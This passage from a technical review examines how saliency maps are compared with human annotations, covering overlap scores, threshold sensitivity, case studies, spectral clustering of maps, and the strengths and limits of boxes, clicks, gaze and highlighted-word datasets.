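A case can meet more than one of the definitions in the table. IoU can never exceed the smaller of GTC and SC, so if either is low, IoU is low too. Every sufficient subset case (low GTC) and every context dependent case (low SC) therefore also meets the condition for sufficient context, provided "low" means the same number for all three scores.

The same saliency map can score as both sufficient subset and sufficient context, even though the descriptions of these two patterns contradict each other. Boggust and colleagues describe sufficient context as the pattern in which the model "does not rely on a single ground truth feature", meaning nothing the person marked. But suppose a person marks 20 pixels and the saliency set is a single pixel in the middle of them. SC is 1, and GTC and IoU are both 1/20. These scores fit sufficient context as well as sufficient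 subset, although the map lies entirely on the object.

A stricter IoU cut-off doesn't remove the problem, since a small enough saliency set inside a large enough box will always fall below it. Only requiring an IoU of exactly zero separates the two patterns cleanly, because the sets then share nothing and SC can't be high. This rule fits the verbal description but is fragile for photographs, where one stray salient pixel inside the box would move an input out of the pattern.

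Boggust and colleagues don't set fixed values for "high" and "low" scores. Their appendix advises choosing the values from the distribution of scores, and the instructions published with their code don't give any. Two analysts could therefore follow the paper faithfully and sort the same inputs differently.

The 100-pixel image from the previous section shows how much depends on these choices. A person marked 20 pixels, and 8 of the 10 pixels in the saliency set were inside the marked region. Lowering the threshold on the same map would make more pixels count as salient. Suppose 15 of the top 20 pixels and 18 of the top 40 are inside the region. In this illustration, "high" means at least 0.7, "low" means at most 0.5, and the model's answer is right.

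| Salient pixels | Shared with G | SC | GTC | IoU | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | Sufficient subset, sufficient context |
| 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | None |
| 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.43 | Context dependent, sufficient context |

The model and the saliency map are the same in every row. An analyst would report that the model needs only part of the object if the threshold were strict, but that it relies on the background if the threshold were loose. At the intermediate threshold, the map matches the marked region best but fits no pattern, because its IoU of 0.60 is neither high nor low. The other two rows also count as sufficient context, even though 80% of the salient pixels in the first one lie on the object.

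A strict enough threshold turns any map whose peak is on the object into a sufficient subset. A loose enough threshold makes the whole image salient. If the marked region fills 20% of the image, GTC is then 1 and SC is 0.20, so any map would be context dependent. If the marked region filled 80% of the image instead, the same useless map would have an IoU of 0.80 and would count as human aligned.

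A simpler rule that uses only GTC and SC, with a single cut-off for each, would avoid the double classification by assigning each input to exactly one pattern. If both are above the cut-off, the input is human aligned or a confuser. If only SC is above it, the model used a subset of the object, and if only GTC is above it, the model used the object plus its surroundings. The remaining inputs are classed as sufficient context or distractor. With a cut-off of 0.5, the three rows above become sufficient subset, human aligned and context dependent, but these labels still depend on the threshold. The rule also separates an SC of 0.49 from one of 0.51, and it treats a map that is 45% on the object as if the model had used only the context. To limit sufficient context and distractor to cases where the model did use only the context, an analyst would need another cut-off close to zero.

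Defining "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores makes the frequencies of the patterns much less informative about the model. If "high" means the top quarter, a quarter of the inputs have a high IoU however bad the maps are. Comparing two models by their shares of human aligned cases would therefore be meaningless unless both used the same numerical thresholds. The patterns remain useful for finding inputs to inspect, since they still separate the most aligned cases from the least aligned.

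Fixed cutoffs don't carry over well either. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer computed the same three scores for 100 ImageNet photographs, using four models and two saliency methods. Their human sets combined regions marked by several people. Of the eight combinations, the lowest mean IoU (0.079) and the highest (0.264) both belonged to the same image classifier, Swin Transformer. The low value came from XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, and the high value from Grad-CAM. If "low" meant an IoU below 0.15, a typical photograph would count as sufficient context or distraction under XRAI but not under Grad-CAM. Someone who reads the pattern names as descriptions of the model would draw opposite conclusions about it from the two methods.

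So the names are best treated as labels for a combination of model, saliency method, threshold and annotation. A developer can still use them to check whether a new version of a model uses more background than the old one, as long as the other three stay the same and the cut-offs come from the old version's scores.

### Three case studies

Boggust and colleagues tried the method with two users and demonstrated a third use themselves. One user was a board-certified dermatologist, who spent about 30 minutes deciding whether to trust a model that classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. The researchers had trained the model on a public collection, and it was right 82.2% of the time when the two classes were equally common. The collection's outlines of the lesions served as the human set, and LIME's top five patches were again the saliency sets.

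The dermatologist began with cases in which the model was right and relied on the lesion, and remarked that "obviously it does a pretty good job". In the context dependent cases, the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so the dermatologist wondered whether the model was picking up changes too subtle for people to see. The sufficient subset cases caused some concern because the model had ignored parts of the lesion with meaningful signs of cancer.

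In many cases, the model had relied on the skin near the edge of the picture or on objects unrelated to the lesion. Some of these objects appeared only in the benign photographs, so a model could answer "benign" whenever one was present and always be right within the collection. In a clinic, the same objects could easily appear beside a malignant lesion. The dermatologist would have tolerated a few such cases, but said "I would discard the model" after seeing how many there were.

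That verdict seems sound, mainly because the objects did occur in only one of the two classes, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the overlap scores. The dermatologist's reasoning is less secure, because the dermatologist was reacting to the size of a group, which depends on where somebody set the cut-off for "low". A more generous cut-off would have made the same model look worse. The researchers also trained the model for only four passes through the data, and an error rate of almost one in five gives a doctor reason to hesitate even without a saliency map.

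The other user was a machine-learning researcher who co-invented Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a method that finds small groups of features that are each enough for the model's decision. The researcher used SIS saliency sets to examine a model that predicted ratings of a beer's appearance from reviews. While developing SIS, the researcher had skimmed a large unsorted file of such reviews. The session was therefore more informative than a first look at the data would have been, because the researcher could compare it with the earlier analysis, though only from memory.

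Most of the reviews had a high SC, which the researcher took as a sign that SIS was capturing meaningful words. The team that developed SIS had used an equivalent score in its own analysis. Low GTC was almost guaranteed because the annotators had marked whole sentences, while SIS looks for the fewest words sufficient for the model's prediction. If a marked sentence has 15 words and SIS returns two of them, SC is 1 but GTC and IoU are only 0.13. Even a model that relies on exactly the right words would therefore rarely count as human aligned, so sufficient subset is the pattern to hope for when SIS is compared with whole-sentence annotations.

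Even there, the researcher found that in some reviews the single word "beautiful" was enough for a correct prediction about appearance. The word expresses general approval and could just as well describe the taste, but the overlap scores didn't reveal the problem because it was inside the marked sentence. In other reviews, the same reliance on a single word led to wrong predictions. (Boggust and colleagues place those under "insufficient context", which isn't one of their eight patterns. They probably mean the distractor pattern, the counterpart of sufficient context for wrong answers.) The researcher had noticed earlier that single positive words could drive a prediction, but had not identified particular words like "beautiful" as quickly.

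The sufficient context cases revealed errors in the annotations. In these cases, the model was right but used only words outside the marked sentence. In several reviews, this was because the annotator had missed a relevant passage or marked the wrong one. The researcher had never come across a wrongly annotated review before. In the dermatologist's session, the same pattern pointed to a defective model. In both sessions, it took someone who knew the subject to tell whether the model or the human data was at fault.

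The third use needs no annotated dataset. Boggust and colleagues use plain gradients to compute a saliency map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, not just the one the model predicted. A user then paints over any part of a photograph, and the program lists the categories whose maps overlap most with the painted part. In their example, the photograph shows a person with an otterhound, a large shaggy dog.

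Painting over the dog's face and body returned three breeds of dog, though not the otterhound. Painting over only the head or only the snout also returned breeds of dog. The person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", and a patch of stone wall behind them returned categories related to rocks, such as "cliff". ImageNet has no category for hands, and the results for the person's hand included "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which often appear in photographs with a hand.

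Some category has to come first whatever a user paints, so a single entry in such a list is weak evidence. The three dog breeds are stronger evidence, because roughly 120 of the 1,000 categories are dog breeds, and three categories drawn at random would all be breeds only about once in 600 tries. The hand is harder to interpret. It suggests that the model may rely on hands to recognise cleavers, which Boggust and colleagues say needs further analysis. The list ranks categories by where their gradients are large, not by the scores the model gives them, so the model may have given "cleaver" a negligible score for this photograph.

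For the same reason, overlap with a painted region doesn't test whether a feature is necessary or sufficient for a category, although Boggust and colleagues write that the tool helps users find features that are both. To test whether the snout is sufficient for "dog", somebody would have to hide the rest of the picture, and to test whether it is necessary, they would have to hide the snout. The tool is useful for deciding which of these experiments to run.

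Two users are enough to show that people outside the research team can work with the patterns and that the patterns can help them find real faults, since this takes only one clear case and there were several. Two sessions can't show how often users would find such faults. No second dermatologist spent the same half-hour with the same maps in random order for comparison. Boggust and colleagues suggest that a random selection might not have revealed the problem, which is plausible for a rare fault but less so for a common one.

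The two sessions also don't show how often users would reject a sound model, because both users examined models that turned out to have faults. A better test would plant a known fault in some models but not others, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with images of wolves in snow, and give some users the sorted patterns and others an unsorted set of maps. The measures would be how many faults each group found and how many sound models it rejected. Even a good result would hold only for the saliency method used. Boggust told MIT News that the technique inherits the errors of the saliency methods it is based on.

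### How people judge maps that cover too much or too little

Once sorting has picked out the right maps, a person still has to look at them. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) studied that step with 90 participants, about half of them college students and the rest recruited online. The participants judged whether Grad-CAM maps captured the objects in ImageNet photographs. The researchers had exact outlines of the objects, so they could choose the maps by GTC and SC.

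They set the score bands in advance and left gaps between them. A score up to 0.25 was low, one from 0.35 to 0.65 was medium, and one of at least 0.75 was high. A map with high GTC and low SC "overestimates" the object, covering it and much else. One with low GTC and high SC "underestimates" it, and one with medium scores on both is partially aligned. These bands separate the groups clearly but leave out many maps. In the 100-pixel example, the saliency set of 10 pixels has a GTC of 0.40 and the set of 40 has an SC of 0.45. Each is a medium score paired with a high one, so neither map would have qualified for the study.

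Each participant saw 60 photographs, 20 for each type of alignment. For every photograph, the participant saw nine drawings of its saliency map and selected all those that captured the object well. Thirty people saw heatmaps, which show every score as a colour. Another 30 saw contour lines, like those on a hiking map, and the remaining 30 saw masks that showed only the pixels above a threshold. The nine drawings differed in settings such as that threshold.

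People accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine drawings when the map overestimated the object and 2.41 when it underestimated it. The researchers adjusted for IoU in their statistical analysis, so differences in IoU can't explain this. Participants seem to have been fairly forgiving as long as the map covered the object, even though the researchers had told them to also consider whether the salient region was mostly limited to the object.

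This leniency is a problem for someone looking for spurious cues. A map that covers both a horse and a copyright tag overestimates the horse, while a map that covers only the horse's head underestimates it and is probably more reassuring. Someone checking maps by eye may still accept the first and question the second. This is a reason to compute SC, which falls whenever the map extends beyond the object, however well it covers the object itself.

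Part of the data supports a more charitable explanation of the participants' choices. A saliency set treats every pixel above the threshold alike, but a heatmap shows which of them matter most. If the bright centre of a map is on the object and the pale fringe is on the grass, a viewer may reasonably ignore the fringe. For each 0.1 increase in IoU, people accepted about 0.85 more of the contour drawings and 0.80 more of the heatmaps, but only 0.44 more of the masks. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant with heatmaps accepted six drawings, while a participant with masks of the same saliency map accepted three. The preference for overestimating maps was also strongest with contours and heatmaps.

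The thresholds people preferred fit this too. When a map overestimated the object, they tended to choose a higher threshold, which shrinks the visible region towards the object, and when a map underestimated it, they tended to choose a lower one. In effect, they adjusted each map to fit the object as closely as possible. An analyst who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the most sensible pattern does the same, and also risks making the model look more human than it is.

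Responses also differed considerably between maps with nearly the same IoU, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that automatic scores cannot adequately replace human judgement of alignment. Their conclusion holds for the question they studied, whether a map captures an object. Most participants were not specialists, and none had to decide whether a model was trustworthy. The study used a single saliency method, with smooth, blurry maps, and people may react differently to the scattered dots that plain gradients produce.

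### Finding patterns without human annotations

All eight patterns require a human set for every input. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) works without human sets because it compares saliency maps with each other. Lapuschkin and colleagues used it to find that the aeroplane classifier relied on blue padding.

The procedure starts by computing a saliency map for every image of one category, such as "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation for this. The program shrinks the maps to the same size so that it can compare them position by position, then links each map to the most similar ones to form a network. If the classifier has several distinct ways of recognising a horse, the network should fall into several tightly linked groups with few links between them.

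The method is called "spectral" because the program finds those groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix, the graph Laplacian. Each map has a row in the matrix. The diagonal entry is the map's number of links, and the other entries are −1 for a linked map and 0 for an unlinked one. In practice the links can have different strengths, and the matrix is usually rescaled. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups.

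In a small example with six maps, three highlight the rider and three highlight a corner of the picture, and each map is linked to the two others of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. Real groups are rarely so separate. If one link joins a rider map to a corner map, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now zero, but there is still a large jump after the second value. SpRAy uses this jump, the eigengap, to estimate how many groups there are. The eigenvectors for the small eigenvalues then provide coordinates in which the members of a group lie close together, and an ordinary clustering algorithm assigns each map to a group.

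In the last step, a person looks at a few images from each group and works out what they have in common. The program can't distinguish a horse's head from a copyright tag or determine which is a legitimate reason to answer "horse".

As the first section described, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag in two of the four groups of horse photographs, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones. It presumably used the tag in the same way in both. But SpRAy compares positions, and resizing pictures of different proportions to the same size changes the tag's shape and position. SpRAy therefore split one strategy into two groups.

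Overlap scores would have grouped these photographs differently. PASCAL VOC supplies boxes around the horses, and a map that stays on the tag barely overlaps them, whatever the format of the picture. All the tagged photographs that the classifier got right would come under sufficient context. So would photographs in which it relied on hurdles and other riding scenery, although SpRAy put these in a separate group. An analyst who has boxes could combine the two methods by first selecting the inputs with low overlap and then clustering their maps to separate the tag from the hurdles.

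In a reproducibility study of methods for dealing with spurious correlations, Delzer and Bender (2026) report that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex and when some groups are much rarer than others. These limits matter for correcting models as well as diagnosing them. Many correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the spurious cue, and SpRAy is a natural candidate for producing them automatically because labelling by hand is often infeasible.

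The way the program works suggests why both conditions cause trouble. The copyright tag was a favourable case because it was small, looked much the same each time and stayed in one corner. When a cue can appear anywhere in the picture, the maps that show it differ as much from each other as from the other maps. A cue such as a colour or texture may lie on the object itself, so a classifier that relies on it produces a map like that of a classifier that recognises the object's shape.

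Linking maps to their nearest neighbours can miss rare groups. Suppose the program links every map to its ten nearest neighbours, and only five maps in the category highlight the cue. Each of the five can link to at most four others in the group, so at least six of its links must go to maps that don't highlight the cue. Because most of its links lead outside, the group will probably be absorbed into a larger one. Rare groups are often the ones that matter. If nearly all the horse photographs carried a tag, the few without it would be the best evidence of how the classifier behaves when the tag is missing.

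Overlap scores don't have this weakness because they treat each input separately. A photograph with no overlap goes to the end of the list even if it is the only one of its kind. But like SpRAy, overlap scores have difficulty with cues that lie on the object. If a classifier recognises a malignant lesion by a surgeon's ink mark drawn across it, the saliency map will fall inside the outline of the lesion, and the photograph will count as a sufficient subset or even as human aligned. SpRAy might still group such photographs together if the mark is usually in the same place.

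## How well annotations, clicks and gaze represent human reasoning

Researchers who use an overlap score treat the human set, G, as a record of what mattered to a person. They collect G in four main ways and ask people a different question in each.

| Human data | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Box or mask around an object | Where is the thing? | Which parts of it, or of its surroundings, a person needs |
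| Highlighted words | What justifies the label? | Evidence that the annotator used but did not mark |
| Clicks or deblurring | What would someone need to see? | Other parts that would have served equally well |
| Eye gaze | Where did people look? | What they took from the places they looked at |

Good data for one of these questions can be poor data for another.

### What a box leaves out

Suppose a box of 200 × 200 pixels surrounds a dog, and the dog's face fills 50 × 50 pixels of it. A person who recognises the dog from its face alone uses 2,500 of the box's 40,000 pixels. If we scored that person against the box as we would a model, they would get an SC of 1 but a GTC and an IoU of only 0.06. An exact outline of the dog would remove the background in the corners of the box, but the person's GTC and IoU would still be low.

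A low GTC on a right answer therefore doesn't show whether a model differs from people or resembles them. In one photograph used by Boggust and colleagues, the model labels a tractor correctly while its saliency map picks out the tyre. This is the sufficient subset pattern, and a map that picked out the dog's face would show it too. According to Boggust and colleagues, the annotation may include more than anyone needs, or the model may rely on a part that won't generalise. A face is strong evidence for a dog, whereas a large tyre could belong to several kinds of vehicle, but the box can't distinguish between the two cases.

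A box around a hockey puck may be too small, since a person may need to see the rink to tell what the small black disc is. Context can be real evidence, and *Ice Hockey Puck Localization Using Contextual Cues* (2025) uses the players to help locate a puck that is blurred or hidden. But *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) describes a classifier that labelled every photograph in a set of hockey scenes as "puck" although none contained one. It had learned to recognize the players and the edge of the rink instead of the puck, because the puck is very small in most photographs and sometimes not visible at all. *SpurLens* (2025) lists goalie sticks and ice among the spurious cues for "hockey puck" in newer models that take both images and text.

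Widening G to include the rink would hide this fault. A classifier that responds only to ice and players would then score almost perfectly, because the puck fills a negligible share of the region. A person presumably uses the rink to work out what the disc is, but wouldn't report a puck if the disc were missing. A region can include both the disc and the rink, but it can't show that one matters only in combination with the other.

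The two studies on spurious cues tested models, so they don't show how much people depend on the rink to recognize a puck. Researchers could test this by showing people the disc on a plain background, the rink with the disc erased, and the two together. If people name the puck only in the last version, they need both the disc and the rink to recognize it.

### Sharpening a blurred picture

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected data on which parts of a photograph people need to see to answer a question about it. In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" Paid online workers received a blurred photograph and a question, and dragged the mouse over the parts they wanted to sharpen. A second group then tried to answer the questions from the partly sharpened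 photographs.

The researchers tried three versions of the task.

| What the first group saw | Accuracy of the second group |
|---|---|
| Blurred photograph and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred photograph, question and correct answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred photograph, question, correct answer and original photograph | 71.2% |
| (No first group: the second group saw the original photograph) | 80.0% |

In the first version, people often stopped too early. Someone might find two players, answer "two" and never sharpen the part that showed a third. Knowing the answer fixed this, because people kept looking until they had found everything it referred to. The third version gave people the most information but produced the worst maps. Das and colleagues describe this version as counterintuitive, since workers had to imagine someone who couldn't see what they saw. People may be poor judges of what another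 person would need to see, even when they can see it themselves.

The second version came within 1.3 percentage points of the original photographs, so the sharpened regions seem to have been nearly sufficient. However, the second group also saw the rest of the picture blurred, and the comparison didn't include a fully blurred photograph. Some questions need little detail, and people may have answered those from the blur alone.

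The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT (for "human attention"), has maps for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation questions. The three maps collected for each validation question had a mean rank correlation of 0.62 with one another. The researchers then shrank every map to 14 × 14 cells and compared the human maps with the attention weights of two neural networks.

| Map compared with the human maps | All validation questions | Without centred human maps |
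|---|---|---|
| Stacked Attention Network | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (question level) | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Program that predicts free viewing | 0.50 | −0.06 |

The last row shows a program that predicts where people look when they have no task. Its maps matched the human maps far better than either network's did, even though it was not given the question. This was mainly because both the program's maps and the human maps favoured the centre of the picture. Their correlations with a map that peaks in the middle were 0.88 for the program and 0.46 for the humans. People wrote the questions while looking at the photographs, so they probably asked about prominent things, which are often in the middle.

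To remove this effect, Das and colleagues discarded every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. The program's correlation with the remaining maps was below zero, and both networks did better than the program. This correction is rather severe, because a program that favours the centre is bound to do badly on maps that avoid it. The networks' correlations also fell, which suggests that much of their original agreement with the human maps came from the centre too.

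The network figures are outdated because they describe designs from 2015 and 2016, the better of which answered 62.1% of questions correctly. They also concern attention weights, which can differ from a saliency map. The human maps are still in use, although *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) points out that they contain noise where people sharpened irrelevant regions.

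### Two games that collect clicks

A sharpened photograph shows what one person thought another would need to see. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) included that second person in the task. In their online game, Clicktionary, a "teacher" sees a photograph and a "student" sees a blank image. The teacher paints over the photograph with the mouse, revealing small patches to the student, who types guesses. Once started, the painting continues until the student names the object or gives up. Each patch must be close to the last, so the teacher can't scatter patches across the picture. Pairs compete to use as few patches as possible.

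The revealed parts are sufficient once the student answers correctly. The researchers then average the patches over all pairs to get an importance map. For a photograph of glasses, the frame mattered more than the lenses. However, the averaged map doesn't match what any one student saw, and pairs that needed fewer patches produced more concentrated maps.

Clicktionary covered only a few hundred images because it was hard to find two players at the same time. Its successor, ClickMe, replaced one player with a neural network. In *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) showed each player a photograph labelled with its category and asked them to paint the parts most informative for recognising the object. The network had seven seconds to identify the object from those parts, and players earned more points the faster it succeeded. The game drew 1,235 players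 and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

Players do not seem to have learned what the network responds to, since the 200 most frequent players were no more successful in the second half of their rounds than in the first (53.6% in both). If they had, the maps would partly reflect the network. However, Linsley and colleagues kept the maps from rounds in which the network never recognised the object, so there is no evidence that the parts players selected in those rounds were enough even for the network to recognise it.

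Players agreed fairly well. Two random players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different photographs. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of 0.66 between the averaged maps of two random halves of the ClickMe players. The equivalent figures for three Clicktionary experiments were 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85.

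Fel and colleagues consider the Clicktionary maps more reliable than the ClickMe maps, but part of the difference comes from the number of players. Averaging over more players removes more individual quirks, and 23 pairs played every photograph in the first Clicktionary experiment, while ClickMe has about 2.4 maps per photograph. High agreement within one group also doesn't guarantee that a new group will produce the same map. The first two Clicktionary experiments shared ten photographs, on which the two groups' maps correlated at only 0.55.

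Linsley and colleagues also tested whether people can categorize an image from the ClickMe regions alone. They flashed partly masked photographs for 400 milliseconds, and 120 participants had to decide quickly whether each showed an animal. Performance reached its maximum when 40% of the important features were visible, which was 6% of the pixels. When the visible parts came from a map of free viewing instead, people needed the full image to do as well. This is the most direct evidence that clicks capture something people need. But detecting an animal is much easier than the task in the game, where the categories include individual breeds of dog. A snout may be enough to show that a photograph contains an animal, but not enough to identify the breed.

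Fel and colleagues report that people tend to click on the faces of animals and the useful parts of objects, such as the spade of a shovel, and mark little context. This supports the idea that a person recognises a dog by its face. It is weaker evidence about whether people can do without context, because the players already knew the category and had to convey it quickly.

### Where people look

Clicks and gaze can differ a great deal. In the third Clicktionary experiment, the click maps had a correlation of only 0.14 with maps of people's attention during free viewing. The attention maps came from mouse movements, a common substitute for eye-tracking. Someone with no task may look at whatever is bright or unusual, whereas a teacher in Clicktionary has to choose the parts that identify the object.

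The task also matters within a single study. *HumanVQA* (2026) used webcams to record gaze while people answered questions about pictures. In its examples, gaze was spread out when the picture came first and concentrated on the relevant regions when the question came first. The comparison is preliminary, with gaze maps averaged over only three to five people. Still, a researcher who compares a question-answering model with gaze needs to know when the viewers saw the question, because if they saw it after the picture, much of the gaze data comes from people who didn't yet know what they were looking for.

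Gaze has two further limits as a record of the evidence people use. First, it includes things they looked at and rejected. A person searching a street for a dog may look at a bin and a child first, and those fixations still count. Second, it misses what people can use without looking at it directly. In the ClickMe test, 400 milliseconds left time for perhaps one or two fixations, so a gaze recording would have reduced each trial to a point or two, however much of the animal the person took in.

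### Whether highlighted words are reliable

A person can justify a decision with words that had little influence on it. In HateXplain, a widely used dataset of about 20,000 social media posts, the person who highlighted the words may not have labelled the post. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three workers label each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify that label. The researchers tried to assign the highlighting to workers who had labelled the post, but this wasn't always possible.

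Agreement between annotators varies widely, and the published figures don't all measure the same thing. The ones below use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Dataset | What the annotators did | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Checked highlights made by a language model | 0.84 |
| CoLA (ungrammatical sentences) | Checked highlights made by a language model | 0.64 |
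| HateXplain | Labelled posts | 0.42 |
| HateXplain | Highlighted words | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain (Portuguese comments) | Labelled comments | 0.75 |
| HateBRXplain | Highlighted words | 0.62 |

The SST-2 and CoLA figures come from *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026). Mihaila attributes the high agreement on SST-2 to clear words such as "excellent" and "terrible". But according to the appendix, the two annotators were verifying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's highlights for 195 film reviews and 51 sentences. Two people who both accept most of the same reasonable highlights will agree with each other, so these figures probably overstate how often they would have chosen the same words on their own.

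Mihaila also gives 0.46 for HateXplain. In the original paper, that number follows the description of how workers labelled the posts, so it appears to measure agreement on the labels. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates agreement on labels from agreement on rationales, and is the source of the other figures in the table. It also cites earlier findings that people can agree on a label but differ in their reasons, or the reverse.

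Better training can raise agreement. For *X-MuTeST* (2026), another hate speech dataset, annotators agreed more when they marked the texts again after extra guidance sessions. Some of that agreement comes from the instructions, so the data is a better standard for a model that should follow them but a weaker record of how untrained readers think.

The labels may also be wrong, which matters because the eight patterns depend on whether the model's answer is correct. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that appeared to misclassify 597 of 1,922 HateXplain posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels problematic, so more than half of the apparent mistakes could fall under the wrong pattern. Because they reviewed only posts where the model and the label disagreed, this isn't an estimate of the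 error rate in the whole dataset.

Pafla and colleagues had 136 people judge a question-answering system's answers, shown with various kinds of explanation. Participants rated highlights made by people as more helpful than machine saliency maps, but those who trusted the system and its explanations more tended to judge the answers less accurately. The system was wrong half the time by design, which gave distrustful participants an advantage, but highlights can evidently seem helpful even when the answer is wrong.

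### Whether highlighted words are enough for a decision

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, tested the highlights in six datasets on models. They used two scores, where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose from the full text:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p with the full text − p with only the highlights)

comprehensiveness = max(0, p with the full text − p without the highlights)

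Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both range from 0 to 1. Sufficiency is high if the highlights alone support the answer, and comprehensiveness is high if removing the highlights reduces support for the answer.

Human highlights often scored low on sufficiency or comprehensiveness. In one example, the model had to check a claim that the album "No Way Out" came out in 1997. The annotator's highlights left out the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In another, a comment contained two insults and the annotator had marked only one. Sufficiency was 1.0, but comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other insult remained when the marked one was removed. For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models tested, average comprehensiveness ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5 across the datasets.

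Low scores don't necessarily mean the highlights are bad, since the test uses a model as the reader. A model that never learned that "sits" contradicts "laying" will fail on highlights that any person would understand. On five of the six datasets, the same highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler models. High scores can also mislead. A comment with no attack has no highlights, yet this empty set got a sufficiency of 0.97 because the model predicts "no attack" when given no text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much better the highlights do than an empty input.

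They also measured accuracy, where the results were more favourable. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate with only the highlighted words than with the full text, at least when it had also trained on highlights. But annotators usually know the label when they highlight, and a model trained on highlights could learn something about the label just from how much they mark. In E-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, annotators marked close to 40% of the words when it did and 16% when the relation was neutral.

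It would be more informative to give the highlights to people who haven't seen the label, as Das and colleagues did with the sharpened photographs.

### Necessary and sufficient evidence

A dog's face is usually sufficient for a person to answer "dog", but it is rarely necessary, because people can recognise a dog from its body and tail alone.

Das and colleagues point out that adding more of the picture to a sufficient region leaves it sufficient, so a map of sufficient evidence can be as large as the whole picture. They consider the search for the smallest sufficient region ill-posed for pixels, because people would still see a cat if random pixels of it were blacked out. They suggest that necessary and sufficient evidence may need to be defined by something more meaningful than pixels.

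An image may also contain several regions that are each sufficient. If a photograph shows two cats of equal size and the question is "Is there a cat?", either cat is enough to answer it. But if the annotator marks both, a model that relies on one gets a GTC and an IoU of only 0.5. If the question is instead "How many cats are there?", the model needs both cats, yet it gets the same scores for using one, because the annotator marks the same pixels and G doesn't record whether one region is enough or all of them are needed.

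For text, Carton and colleagues recovered some of this information by removing highlighted words at random, a few more each time, and measuring how quickly the two scores fell. If the remaining highlights and the removed words each support the answer, the highlights contain alternatives. If removing a few words leaves neither set able to support the answer, the words depend on each other. Film reviews and personal attacks showed the first pattern. E-SNLI and a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions require several sentences showed the second.

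Combining people's annotations can erase alternatives. If three people each mark a different word that would justify the label, a majority vote leaves no words highlighted. Keeping every marked word preserves all three, but penalises a model that uses only one. Muscato and colleagues favour graded highlights, in which each word's weight reflects how many people chose it. These weights preserve the disagreement, but don't show whether one word would have been enough.

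A simple alternative is to keep each person's set separate and score the model against the one it matches best. A model that relies on any one of the three words then gets an IoU of 1. This score tends to rise as more people annotate an input, so scores are comparable only between inputs with the same number of annotators.

### Concepts instead of regions

In *Abstraction Alignment*, Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) propose representing human knowledge as a graph that links specific concepts to more general ones, such as "rose" and "tulip" to "flower". Such graphs often exist already. WordNet links English words this way, and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases links diagnoses.

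The method assigns the model's probability for each possible answer to the matching concept, then adds up these probabilities to get the probability of each more general concept. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a rose 0.5 for "rose" and 0.4 for "tulip". The probability of "flower" is then at least 0.9, so most of the uncertainty disappears one level up. If a second model gives 0.5 for "rose" and 0.4 for "bus", its probability for "flower" might be only 0.5. Both models give the right answer the same probability, but the first model's uncertainty is mostly between concepts that people group together.

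Over a whole dataset, the method measures how much uncertainty disappears at the next level, which concepts the model confuses with each other, and which level or branch of the graph its predictions favour. In a test on an image classifier, most mistakes did not fit the human graph, and the model seemed to group images by visual features such as colour. The method can also examine human data. Four medical experts used it on a collection of clinical records and found that people hadn't always coded diseases according to the World Health Organization's standards. Their comparison also brought up known problems in the official classification, so the graph itself is open to dispute.

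Comparing the model's outputs with a graph of human concepts avoids having to decide which pixels a person needs, but it doesn't show which pixels the model used. The method also assumes that the model's uncertainty reflects the concepts it has learned. A model might confuse roses with tulips because both tend to stand in vases, and its mistakes would still fit the human categories. The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag could put all its probability on "horse" and match the graph perfectly, so researchers would still need a saliency map to find the tag.

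## Comparing whole models with people

An overlap score describes one input. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a number for the model, which Bang and colleagues call explanation alignment:

explanation alignment = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) / N

Aᵢ is the overlap score on input i, and N is the number of inputs. The average is the share of hits for the pointing game and the mean score for IoU. A developer can report either average alongside accuracy and use the two to compare models.

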